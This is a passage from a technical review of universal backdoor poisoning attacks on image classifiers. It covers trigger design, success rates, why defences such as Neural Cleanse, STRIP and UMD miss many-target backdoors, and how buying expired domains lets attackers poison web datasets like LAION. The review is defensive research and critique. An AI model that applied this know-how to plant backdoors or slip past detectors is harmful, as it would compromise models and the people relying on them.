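Success also varied between classes. It was at least 90% for 814 of the 1,000 classes and below 50% for 45, though Lin and colleagues do not give the poison rate for this breakdown. Average clean accuracy was within 0.1 points of the clean model's at each of the three lower poison rates.

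### The cost of fainter patterns

Lin and colleagues trained patterns for five PSNR thresholds and scored their visibility on two other measures, SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares local structure in the original and altered images, and a score of 1 means they are identical. LPIPS compares the features a neural network extracts from the images, and a lower score means they are more similar. The success rates are for a poison rate of 0.62%.

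| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider blend | 19.3 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 92.9% |
| IU, threshold 26 | 26.4 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 93.1% |
| IU, threshold 28 | 28.7 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 92.0% |
| IU, threshold 30 | 30.0 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 91.3% |
| IU, threshold 32 | 32.4 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 83.4% |
| IU, threshold 34 | 34.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 82.0% |

(Lin and colleagues label the experiment behind the IU success rates "0.062%". This is almost certainly a misprint, because it would mean fewer than 800 poisoned images for 1,000 classes.)

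Attack success falls by less than two points as the threshold rises from 26 to 30, then by about eight points at 32. At 26 and 28, IU scores worse than the blend trigger on both SSIM and LPIPS. It is better on all three measures only at 30 and above, and its lead on LPIPS at 30 is small.

PSNR is a crude guide to what people notice, because it averages over the whole image. On a plain mid-grey picture, the Schneider patch, a stark grid in one corner, changes 3.8% of the pixels by about 128 levels, for a PSNR of 20.2 dB. The blend trigger, a tint over the whole image, changes every pixel by about 26 levels, for a nearly identical PSNR of 20.0 dB.

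Lin and colleagues call their triggers imperceptible based on these scores and some enlarged pictures, and report no test with people. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test of similar noise patterns with ten volunteers who knew the field. When no colour value changed by more than 16 levels, which means a PSNR of at least 24 dB, the volunteers judged the noise invisible in 64.5% of the images and rated nearly all the images normal. When values changed by up to 32 levels, they could usually see the noise. These results suggest that most people wouldn't notice IU's patterns at 30 dB, but those patterns are different from the ones tested, and a careful observer might notice them.

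Fainter universal triggers exist, but they need more poisoned data. The triggers of Yin and colleagues had a PSNR of 40.3 dB and an LPIPS of 0.01 on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and they worked more than 99% of the time. The poison rate was 2.5%, or about 32 images per class. The PSNR and LPIPS scores are good partly because each trigger changes only one colour channel in a block covering 0.22% of the picture.

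### Removing the links

Lin and colleagues varied the threshold for adding a link between classes to test whether these links matter. The table shows the attack's success at a poison rate of 0.62%.

| Two classes have a link if | PSNR 26 | PSNR 28 | PSNR 30 | PSNR 32 | PSNR 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.9% | 62.6% | 15.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Fewer than 5 bits differ | 93.1% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 83.4% | 82.0% |
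| Fewer than 10 bits differ | 82.9% | 81.5% | 77.6% | 72.5% | 72.0% |

The links add 9 points at 26 dB and 76 points at 30 dB. Lin and colleagues conclude that linked triggers reinforce each other but interfere with each other when there are too many links.

The effect is large, but its cause is less clear. Removing the links doesn't make the triggers independent, because the network still applies the same learned weights to every code, and similar codes still tend to produce similar patterns. The links might help the victim learn one trigger from another, as Lin and colleagues believe, or they might just help the GCN find patterns that fool a clean model. Lin and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment in which Schneider and colleagues poisoned some classes and measured success on others, so they didn't measure transfer directly.

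The attack's success also depended on the kind of network. With 0.62% of the data poisoned, the success rate was 27.1% for a graph attention network and 0.08%, no better than chance, for a graph transformer. Both networks learn how strongly to connect the classes. Lin and colleagues write that the networks' success against the pretrained model during training didn't carry over to victim models trained on the poisoned data.

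### Code length

At the same poison rate, longer codes worked better, with success rates of 83.8% for 40 bits, 92.7% for 50 and 95.3% for 60. With IU, the longer codes did not need more than eight poisoned images per class, although Schneider and colleagues expected longer codes to need more.

Lin and colleagues explain that with longer codes, fewer classes share a code and therefore a trigger. But shared codes can't account for most of the failures at 40 bits. The Schneider patch reached 95.7% with 30 bits from a similar surrogate, and adding bits can only separate more classes.

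The graph could also explain this. If the threshold stayed at five bits, shorter codes would put more pairs of classes under it and add links to the graph, which reduced success in the previous experiment. A fair test of code length would adjust the threshold to keep the number of links about the same.

### Ten classes

IU did much worse on CIFAR-10, where success was 23.3% at a poison rate of 0.16%, 35.8% at 0.39% and 72.0% at 0.62%. At 0.16%, each of the ten classes has eight poisoned images, the same number per class that gave 93.8% success on ImageNet-1K. A model that ignores the triggers would score 10%, so the attack at 0.16% gained only about 13 points.

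According to Lin and colleagues, ten classes are too few for the triggers to reinforce each other much. That is plausible, but the codes are also a problem, because with ten classes they can have at most nine bits. Two random nine-bit codes differ in fewer than five bits half the time. Unless they changed the threshold, the graph may have linked about half of all pairs of classes, including some with little in common. The images are also much smaller, and no experiment separates these causes.

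### Other victim models

The same method worked at least as well on a ResNet-50 as on a ResNet-18 at every rate except the highest, where the results were about equal. It did much worse on a vision transformer (ViT), which divides a picture into small squares and relates each square to all the others. A ResNet instead slides small filters across the picture.

| Poison rate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
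|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 72.0% | 79.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.39% | 85.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| 0.62% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 75.4% |

With two poisoned images per class, IU therefore depends heavily on the victim model being similar to the surrogate, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can't rely on reaching the 72.0%.

Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in how the two kinds of network represent images. The same gap appears without poisoning. Xu and colleagues tested two existing methods that use a ResNet-50 to craft patterns against ordinary models. The patterns made ResNets output the chosen class 81% to 82% of the time, but vision transformers only about 27%.

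### The Trigger Separability Index

Lin and colleagues also offer a theory of why IU works. Let v be the average shift that a trigger causes in the features. For a target class y and another class k, the shift changes the target's score relative to k by

Δ(k) = (w_y − w_k) · v

where w_y and w_k are the final layer's weights for the two classes, and the dot means multiplying feature by feature and adding up. The Trigger Separability Index (TSI) is

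TSI = mean of Δ(k) ÷ standard deviation of Δ(k)

over all classes k other than the target. A high TSI means that the trigger raises the target's score by a large and similar amount relative to every other class. At 30 dB, the TSI was 6.19 with links and 2.69 without.

From this index Lin and colleagues derive a guarantee for a model with K classes:

ASR ≥ 1 − (K − 1) × exp(−TSI² ÷ 2)

They assume that Δ for a random class follows a distribution whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. The chance that Δ is zero or negative is then at most exp(−TSI² ÷ 2), and they sum this chance over the K − 1 other classes.

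With K = 1,000 and a TSI of 6.19, the guaranteed success rate is 99.9995%, but the measured rate was 91.3%. Without links, the TSI of 4.27 at 28 dB guarantees 88.8%, but the measured rate was 62.6%. The published TSI is presumably an average over target classes, so some weak classes could explain part of the gap, but the derivation also has more basic problems.

It counts an attack as successful if every Δ(k) is positive, which ignores the image's original scores. If a photo scores 9 for "goldfish" and 4 for "school bus", a trigger that raises the bus score by 3 has a positive Δ but still fails. A correct condition would require Δ to exceed the original gap and would allow for images whose features shift less than average, since v is a mean over many images.

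The assumption about the tails is doubtful too. A trigger for "school bus" probably also raises the score for "minibus", so Δ for minibus may be very small. If the average Δ is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.6, a Δ of 1 for minibus is more than five standard deviations below the average, which would be almost impossible under a bell curve. But one such class among 999 hardly changes the standard deviation, so the TSI stays high.

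The TSI does better as a rough description. Its correlation with success is 0.93 across the 15 combinations of link threshold and PSNR, but much of that comes from the runs without links, where both numbers are sometimes very low. In the ten runs with links, the correlation is 0.58. At the five-bit threshold, the TSI is slightly higher at 34 dB than at 30 dB, although success is nine points lower.

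### Backdoor or adversarial perturbation?

IU's attack loss rewards patterns that fool an unpoisoned model. Such universal perturbations predate IU, including targeted ones, which make a model assign almost any image to a chosen class. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes a network that produces targeted patterns for ImageNet classifiers, some of which contain shapes resembling the target class. In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020), patterns that change no colour value by more than 10 levels succeeded 66.6% of the time, averaged over ten target classes. Their PSNR is at least 28 dB, so they are about as faint as IU's. If those tests used the model the patterns were trained on, the success rate would probably be lower on a different model.

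Earlier attacks also used universal perturbations as backdoor triggers. *Silent Killer* (2023) describes an attack that adds such a perturbation to images of a source class and changes their labels to the target class.

Some of IU's success could therefore be unrelated to the poison. In the main tests, the victim and the surrogate are both ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet-1K, so a pattern can easily carry over from one to the other. Lin and colleagues do not report a success rate on an unpoisoned victim.

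Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, did run this control for a similar attack on CIFAR-10. They used a clean model to compute a faint perturbation for each image and target class. The perturbations succeeded 41% to 76% of the time on a clean classifier and 82% to 97% on one trained with 1% poison, depending on the model that produced them. Poisoning added 34 points on average, and the perturbations achieved the rest without it. They may account for less of IU's success, because IU's task is harder without poison: it has one pattern for all images and 1,000 classes to choose from.

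In a related test with one target class, Huang and colleagues found that BadNets and Marksman triggers succeeded less than 1% of the time on a clean model. This is evidence against Doan and colleagues' suspicion that Marksman's generator learns something close to adversarial examples.

The IU results put a minimum on how much of the attack's success comes from poison. On the vision transformer, success rose from 5.1% at the lowest poison rate to 75.4% at the highest. A clean transformer would presumably resist the patterns at least as well as the one with the least poison, so at least 70 points of the higher figure must come from poison. On ResNet-18, success rose from 72.0% to 93.8%, so by the same reasoning only about 22 points can be attributed to poison. The source of the other 72 points is unknown.

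Lin and colleagues had already trained a clean ResNet-18, so they could have run the control by testing it on images with the patterns added. Success near 0.1% would mean that IU needs the poison, as the Schneider attack does. If success were 60%, two poisoned images per class would add only 12 percentage points. The comparison with the blend trigger's 0.4% would then be weak evidence of how efficiently IU uses poison, and most of the attack would still work against a victim who removed every poisoned image.

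## Defences against backdoors with many targets

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the trained model or in the images that users send to it. Many standard methods assume a single target class. Some of these find the target by comparing classes, which fails if every class is a target. Other methods work for any number of targets but need clean images.

Schneider and colleagues tested five defences on their attack, and Lin and colleagues tested eight on IU. Both backdoors largely survived, but much of this resistance may come from the kind of model and the defences' settings rather than the number of targets.

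### Looking for the odd class out

Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest patch that sends images to each class, needs the finished model and some clean images. It builds each patched image by the formula

patched image = (1 − m) × image + m × pattern

where the mask m is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere. The program adjusts the mask and the pattern together, with a penalty for large masks. In a clean model, every class usually needs a fairly large patch, because the patch has to outweigh everything else in the picture. If the model has a backdoor for one class, a small patch is enough for that class, since something close to the attacker's trigger already works.

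Neural Cleanse then gives each class a score:

score = (median size − size for this class) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations, and a score above 2 usually counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose the patches Neural Cleanse finds for ten classes cover 9, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 65, 70 and 75 pixels. The median is 61 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 5, so the class with the 9-pixel patch scores 7.0 and stands out. Now suppose the attacker has planted a trigger for every class, and the sizes are 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 13. The median is 9.5, the MAD is 1.5, and the smallest patch scores only 1.1. Neural Cleanse passes this model, although all ten patches are suspiciously small. A defender with a clean model for comparison would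 see the problem, because the median has dropped from 61 pixels to 9.5.

*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) measured how well Neural Cleanse detects backdoors with several targets that share one trigger. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it detected 85% of the backdoored models with one target, 30% with three and 15% with five. On the German road-sign dataset, it detected 85% with one target and 25% to 35% with 20 or more.

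Neural Cleanse can also repair a model. The defender adds the recovered trigger patch to clean images, keeps the correct labels and trains the model to ignore the patch. Schneider and colleagues tested this repair with the most suspicious trigger. Unlearning one of 1,000 triggers can by itself lower the average attack success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the rate fell by 10.0 points on the model with 2,000 poisoned images. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images lowered it by 9.8 points, so the extra training probably caused most of the drop. The search for triggers is also slow, because 200 steps for each of 1,000 classes add up to 200,000 steps, the same number as in 20 epochs of the original training.

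SPECTRE searches the training data for images whose features don't fit the rest of their class, using robust statistics, which a few extreme values can't distort much. It removes images from only one class. If an attacker labels 500 poisoned images "school bus", SPECTRE can find them all. The Schneider attack puts two poisoned images in each class, so even a perfect choice of images would remove only two of the 2,000 poisoned images, or 0.1%, as Schneider and colleagues point out.

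A defender could run the same search on every class, but two odd images among about 1,280 barely change a class's statistics. A cruder filter could delete the ten oddest images in each class, for a total of 10,000 images, or less than 1% of the dataset. Schneider and colleagues didn't test whether this would remove the poisoned images.

### Removing the backdoor with clean data

The simplest removal method is fine-tuning, in which the victim trains the finished model a little longer on trusted images. None of these images has a trigger, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model to ignore triggers. The backdoor fades only as a side effect, because the weights adjust to the new data and because weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, reduces those that aren't needed for clean images.

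Fine-pruning removes the filters that are mostly inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the rest of the model. This can work well if the backdoor has its own detectors, like the sticker neurons in the BadNets road-sign model.

In neural attention distillation (NAD), the victim fine-tunes one copy of the model, the teacher, on clean images, then trains a second copy, the student, to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher. Squaring the activations of all the filters at each position and adding them up gives a map of where a network responds most strongly, and the student learns to match the teacher's maps. If the teacher has lost the backdoor, this should weaken the backdoor in the student.

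Schneider and colleagues gave each defence 1% of the clean training set, about 12,800 images, and stopped it if clean accuracy fell by more than 2%. They used ResNet-18 models with patch triggers. The table shows attack success after each defence.

| Defence | Class codes, 2,000 poisoned images | Class codes, 5,000 | Class codes, 8,000 | Random triggers, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 100% |
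| Fine-tuning | 70.3% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 73.5% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 70.1% | 95.1% | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| NAD | 73.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 99.9% |

With 2,000 poisoned images the defences cut success by 6 to 10 points, and with 8,000 they made almost no difference.

The random triggers survived about equally well, so the class codes don't explain the resistance. The experiment can't show whether the number of targets does, because the random triggers also target all 1,000 classes and Schneider and colleagues didn't include a single-target model for comparison. But they mention that two of them, Lukas and Kerschbaum, had previously found that backdoored ImageNet-1K models resist these defences, which suggests a more general cause than the number of targets.

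The defences' settings are one possible explanation. They came from the same earlier work, in which Lukas and Kerschbaum optimised them to remove a BadNets patch. Schneider and colleagues looked for better settings for fine-tuning and fine-pruning and found no significant improvement, but some of the tests were still very mild. For example, fine-tuning ran for 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, half the rate at the end of the original training. At those settings, weight decay alone shrinks a weight by only about 2.5%, even allowing for momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

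Fine-pruning was milder still. The original settings removed 10% of the filters in the last convolutional layer, but this reduced accuracy too much, so Schneider and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.1%. That layer has 512 filters in a ResNet-18, so 0.1% is about half a filter. If the rate counts whole filters, the defence removed at most one, and the experiment effectively tested fine-tuning again.

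NAD has a similar problem, because its teacher was fine-tuned for only 1,000 steps. Since the attack still had 70.3% success after 5,000 steps, the student probably began imitating a teacher that still had most of the backdoor.

The 2% limit on accuracy loss also affects how much of the backdoor a defence can remove. Schneider and colleagues found that a victim who fine-tunes the model can remove more of the backdoor by accepting a larger loss of accuracy, and that this trade-off is roughly linear.

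More clean data also helps. In a separate test on the model trained on 2,000 poisoned images, fine-tuning removed the backdoor completely within the same accuracy limit, but it needed about 40% of the clean dataset, or 512,466 images. Schneider and colleagues argue that most victims can't check that many by hand. At five seconds per image, checking them would take one person about 18 weeks of full-time work, which is a lot for a small research group but feasible for a large company. A victim with half a million trusted images could also train a new model on them alone, though it would be less accurate.

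Checking images might expose the attack before fine-tuning begins. If the victim draws 12,800 images at random from a dataset with 0.16% poison, about 20 will be poisoned. In the patch version, each of these has a black-and-white grid in the same corner and, almost always, the wrong label. The defence tests start from clean images, so they don't account for the chance that the victim discovers the attack this way. That chance would be smaller with IU, where only the wrong labels are easy to see.

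### Filtering images with STRIP

STRIP mixes each image with several clean pictures and measures how much the model's predictions vary, using the entropy

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gives to each class. If a mixture leaves the model equally split between four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. If the model gives "school bus" 97% and three other classes 1% each, it is 0.24 bits. A trigger should keep the prediction the same whatever the other picture shows, so STRIP flags images with low entropy.

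STRIP needs a trained model and a few clean pictures, and it doesn't assume a single target. Each trigger in a universal backdoor works on any picture, so STRIP should in principle detect it. But mixing a picture with clean ones also fades its trigger. If the model then misreads one square of a grid trigger, it may output a class with a similar code, so the predictions vary more than they would with a single target. This may explain STRIP's difficulties with the Schneider attack, although nobody has tested it.

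Schneider and colleagues report results as the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the chance that a defence rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. STRIP's AUROC was 0.879 on patch triggers and 0.687 on blend triggers.

Even 0.879 isn't much help when so few images are poisoned. If the victim accepts false alarms on 10% of the clean images, STRIP misses 39% of the patch samples and 68% of the blend samples. On ImageNet-1K with 2,000 patch samples, it catches about 1,220 poisoned images and misses about 780. It also flags about 128,000 clean images, so fewer than 1% of the flagged images are poisoned.

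That would make inspecting the flagged images by hand inefficient, but the victim could delete them all and retrain. This would remove a tenth of the clean data and leave less than one poisoned image per class, which might be too few for the attack to work. Schneider and colleagues didn't train a model on a dataset filtered this way. The attacker could respond by adding more poisoned images. If STRIP missed the same 39% of 8,000 patch samples, 3,120 would remain, more than the 2,000 that gave 80.1% success.

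### The tests on IU

Lin and colleagues tried three removal methods on IU, with the same limits of 1% clean data and a 2% loss of accuracy. The triggers had a PSNR of 30 dB.

| Poison rate | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 72.0% | 65.3% | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| 0.39% | 85.8% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 81.1% |
| 0.62% | 91.3% | 85.5% | 87.7% | 84.3% |

(For fine-tuning and fine-pruning at the lowest rate, the drops they list imply a starting point of 73.0%.)

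IU kept most of its success against these defences, but at a poison rate of 0.62% it lost 3.6 to 7.0 points, while the Schneider patch lost less than half a point. The defences can only undo what the model learned from the poison. Some of IU's success may not depend on poison, so a surviving backdoor may not account for all of the remaining 65% to 88%.

Lin and colleagues also tested STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC. SCALE-UP amplifies the pixel values, and IBD-PSC amplifies parts of the model, to see whether the prediction changes. The table shows the AUROC of each method.

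| Detector | 0.16% poison | 0.39% poison | 0.62% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

At a poison rate of 0.16%, IBD-PSC has an AUROC of 0.27 against IU, which means that it rates a clean image as more suspicious than a poisoned one 73% of the time. A defender who reversed its score would have an AUROC of 0.73, almost as good as the 0.75 at the next poison rate, and reversing STRIP's score would give 0.69. A detector with no information about the attack would have an AUROC of about 0.5, and only SCALE-UP is close to that at every rate. These results count against Lin and colleagues' conclusion that IU becomes undetectable at 0.16%.

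Still, a defender couldn't easily use this. IBD-PSC's scores need reversing at a poison rate of 0.16% but not at 0.39%, and a victim doesn't know the poison rate. STRIP's scores need reversing for IU but not for the Schneider patch. Flagging images with unusually high or unusually low scores would cover both cases but raise more false alarms. The results show that these detectors fail when used as designed, not that IU leaves no trace.

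The detectors also had low F1 scores, the highest being 0.13. F1 combines the share of triggered images caught with the share of flagged images that are triggered. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on the defender's cut-off. At a poison rate of 0.39%, IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.75 but an F1 of 0.05, which suggests that the cut-off suited other attacks better. Researchers usually develop defences against much heavier poisoning. The review *SoK* (2025) uses 0.5% to represent a subtle attack and finds that only 5% of defence papers test that rate.

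The last two detectors examine the whole model. MM-BD measures how far each class's score can rise above the others for any input, and looks for a class where this margin is unusually large. It flags a model if the p-value, roughly the chance of such an extreme class in a clean model, is below 0.05. The p-values for IU were 0.075, 0.120 and 0.129, from the lowest poison rate to the highest. Since MM-BD, like Neural Cleanse, compares the classes with each other, a universal backdoor should evade it too.

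BARBIE compares a model with known clean ones and counts how often its measurements fall outside their range. The count rose with the poison rate, from 2 to 3 to 4, but stayed below the limit of 5. Lin and colleagues set this limit using only a few clean models. They give no count for a separate clean model, so it is unclear whether a count of 4 is normal for a clean model.

### Detectors for more than one target

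Other detectors handle several targets, but the papers on the three most relevant ones report no tests against the Schneider attack or IU.

UMD, by Xiang and colleagues, is designed to detect attacks that use one trigger with any mapping from source classes to target classes, including all-to-all. It searches for a small trigger for each pair of classes, such as cat to dog, and then tries that trigger on the other pairs. Since the attacker used a single trigger, a version recovered from one backdoored pair should also work on the other backdoored pairs. UMD groups the pairs whose triggers work on each other and checks whether the triggers in the group are unusually small compared with those of the remaining pairs.

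Averaged over attack types, the defence detected 91% of the backdoored models on both CIFAR-10 and the road signs, and 85% on Imagenette. It wrongly flagged 10% to 20% of the clean models. Knowing the affected pairs also made repair possible. On CIFAR-10 models with several targets, retraining with the recovered triggers lowered average attack success to 11.2% or less.

Xiang and colleagues' closest test to a universal backdoor used ten CIFAR-10 models. Each model had three triggers that worked on every source class, each with a different target. The researchers extended UMD to look for several groups, and it identified all ten models as backdoored and found 28 of the 30 triggers.

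UMD probably wouldn't work against an attack with a trigger for every class. Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs. Three triggers affect 27 of them and leave 63 normal pairs for comparison, but ten triggers affect all 90, so UMD would have no normal pairs to compare against and would fail much as Neural Cleanse does. UMD can handle an all-to-all attack because it affects only ten pairs. The search would also be much larger on ImageNet-1K, which has 999,000 pairs compared with 1,806 for the road signs.

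A detector can avoid this problem by using a fixed standard. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a trigger and treats the model as backdoored if it finds one with a high success rate. It starts from a random trigger and makes small changes, occasionally accepting a worse version so that it doesn't get stuck. It only needs to run the model on images, not see its weights. More targets shouldn't weaken this approach, because almost every class would have a trigger to find. But Popovic and colleagues designed it for single-target, all-to-all and one-to-one attacks, and a search by small random changes might not find a working grid of 30 squares.

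Two other defences don't depend on the target labels. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) describes one for networks that classify points in a graph. It scores how abnormal the trigger's structure and influence are, and it cut the success rates of two multi-target attacks from 90.4% to 0.0% and from 96.0% to 2.2%. For images, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) cleans suspicious regions of an input before the model classifies it. With two triggers in one CIFAR-10 model, the success rate fell from 91.6% to 3.5%. Triggers that vary from image to image still succeeded 16.3% of the time. Two triggers are far fewer than a thousand, but the Schneider patch always covers the same corner, which should make it easier to locate.

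The detector in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* compares a suspect model with clean models, which Neural Cleanse does not do. In the paper's scenario, a consumer authority secretly tests a company that trains models for customers. The authority gives the company the training data and the recipe, and trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models of its own. The distance between two models is the standard deviation, over all test images, of the angle between their final-layer scores. The authority treats a model as suspicious if its median distance from the clean models is above a threshold, which it sets using its own 28 models.

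This gave a perfect Youden's J of 1.00 with all ten CIFAR-10 classes under attack. SODA, a detector that looks for an outlier among the classes, scored 0.14 on the same ordinary models and 0.21 on models trained to resist adversarial examples. It scored 0.64 on those resistant models when only one class was under attack. The 95% confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 0.80, with 28 models tested.

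In these backdoors, the attacker trains the model to put unrelated photos in a class, such as fruit under "horse", instead of adding a pattern to images as the Schneider attack does. They also need far more poisoned data. For each class under attack, the attacker adds a group of related CIFAR-100 classes, with 2,500 training images per group. Ten groups add 25,000 images to the original 50,000, so a third of the data is poisoned, compared with 0.16% in the smallest Schneider attack. Models trained on so much unrelated material should be easier to tell from clean ones.

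The authority also has a clean dataset and suspects the company that trains the model, whereas a victim of the Schneider attack trains the model on data that someone else has poisoned. If the victim had a clean copy of that data, they could train on it instead. The method also takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse the results.

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CASCADE, a detector that filters poisoned pairs out of the captioned pictures used to train models like CLIP. It first looks for pairs in which the caption doesn't match the picture. It then treats the 100 most suspicious pairs as examples of poison and compares their captions with those it is unsure about, since captions written for the same target class tend to be alike. Its AUROC was at least 0.985 in all seven attacks with two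 targets, and at least 0.982 with three.

The second step is unlikely to work with 1,000 targets. A hundred captions could cover at most a tenth of the targets, and captions about buses, teapots and goldfish have little in common. At CASCADE's usual poison rate of 0.5%, three targets get thousands of poisoned captions each, while the Schneider attack can work with two images per class.

The first step doesn't depend on the number of targets because it needs only a mismatch between the picture and the text. Almost every poisoned image in the Schneider attack and IU has one. A simpler check, which uses CLIP to score how well each caption fits its picture, had an average AUROC of 0.961 across nine single-target attacks. Its lowest score, 0.786, was on an attack that keeps the labels correct. To catch every poisoned pair, this check had to flag 46% of the clean ones on average, compared with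 5.8% for CASCADE. Neither Schneider and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report testing a check of this kind, which would require a trusted model and would also flag ordinary labelling mistakes.

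## Access to real training data and other kinds of model

The experiments gave the attacker several advantages that may be hard to get outside a laboratory. The attacker could change labels as well as images, put poisoned samples in every class, and use a public surrogate model that represented images much as the victim's model did. The victim trained its model from scratch, and the triggers reached the finished model unaltered.

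### Buying a share of a dataset

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Users download the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years after the list was compiled. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that some of those sites' domain names have since expired. Someone who buys an expired domain can serve different pictures from the old addresses, and most of the lists gave downloaders no way to detect the change.

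They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned pictures. The table shows what share of some datasets was on lapsed domains and how much of it an attacker could have bought for $1,000. The last column is a lower bound.

| Dataset | Pictures | On lapsed domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
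| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

Carlini and colleagues bought a few of the domains to see whether people still download these lists. They served no pictures, logged the requests, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an actual attack and found none. Such an attack would be hard to spot from changed files alone, because about 183 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed at least slightly within a year of its release.

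For text, they studied Wikipedia, which publishes copies of itself on a predictable schedule. If a malicious edit is live when Wikipedia makes a copy, it stays in that copy even if editors undo it minutes later. Ignoring obstacles such as account bans, they estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way.

Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, now publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The most popular download program can check these hashes. But three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, came without hashes.

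Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A victim who kept only identical pictures would lose the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably just been resized or saved in a different format.

### Is 0.15% within reach?

Schneider and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker could poison more than 0.15% of such datasets, which is about the poison rate of their own smallest attacks. For a budget of $1,000, the table shows rates above 0.15% only for the three face datasets, which are old and fairly small. The highest rate for a captioned dataset is 0.12%.

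An attacker with more money could buy more domains, though not all of them were for sale. Lapsed domains held over 0.15% of the pictures in 11 of the 13 datasets that Carlini and colleagues list. (The text of their paper gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for $1,000, which doesn't match their table and may come from an earlier version.) So the statement is right for some datasets but too broad in general.

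However, the number of poisoned images may matter more than their share of the dataset. Even 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 40,000 images, more than three times as many as in the largest Schneider attack.

### Fixed captions and scattered images

An attacker who buys a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, because the captions are in the published list. The universal attacks change both, but replacing a real bus photo with a goldfish picture that carries the "school bus" grid gives the same wrong pair as relabelling the goldfish.

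Carlini and colleagues tested poisoning with fixed captions on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP-style model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a separate test, the attack made an image filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. These results show that fixed captions don't prevent poisoning. They don't show whether a universal backdoor would work, because each attack targeted one picture and used no trigger.

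Fixed captions limit the attacker's choice of class. An attacker who controlled 2,000 random images in a dataset with 1,000 equally large classes would have an average of two per class, as in the smallest Schneider attack, but chance alone would leave about 135 classes with none and 270 with only one. In practice the images would probably be spread less evenly, since a single website tends to have similar pictures. A class with one poisoned image can still be vulnerable if other classes have enough, but nobody has reported results for classes with none.

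These scattered images would be almost useless for an ordinary single-target attack. Schneider and colleagues say such an attack usually needs hundreds of images, and probably no class would have more than about nine. A universal attack can use nearly all of them, because an image labelled "teapot" also helps the model learn the squares in the grid for "ambulance". Schneider and colleagues therefore argue that their attack suits web data better than earlier ones.

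The argument works only if the attacker can't change the labels. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can change them, and could simply label all 2,000 images "ambulance". The method therefore has an advantage only for an attacker like the one Carlini and colleagues describe, and Schneider and colleagues didn't test it under those conditions.

Web captions aren't class labels, either. "Our trip to the coast", for example, doesn't correspond to any class, and models trained on captions learn to match pictures with sentences. Dataset builders may also filter out captions that don't fit their pictures, as the builders of LAION-400M did using CLIP. That filter misses pictures that change after the list is published. The victim could repeat the check after downloading, but Chen and colleagues consider it unreliable because the scores of poisoned and clean pairs overlap substantially.

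### Does a larger dataset need a smaller share of poison?

Schneider and colleagues expect the required share to fall as datasets grow. Whether it does depends on how they grow. If a dataset has K classes with n images each, and the attack needs m poisoned images per class, then

poison rate = (m × K) ÷ (n × K) = m ÷ n

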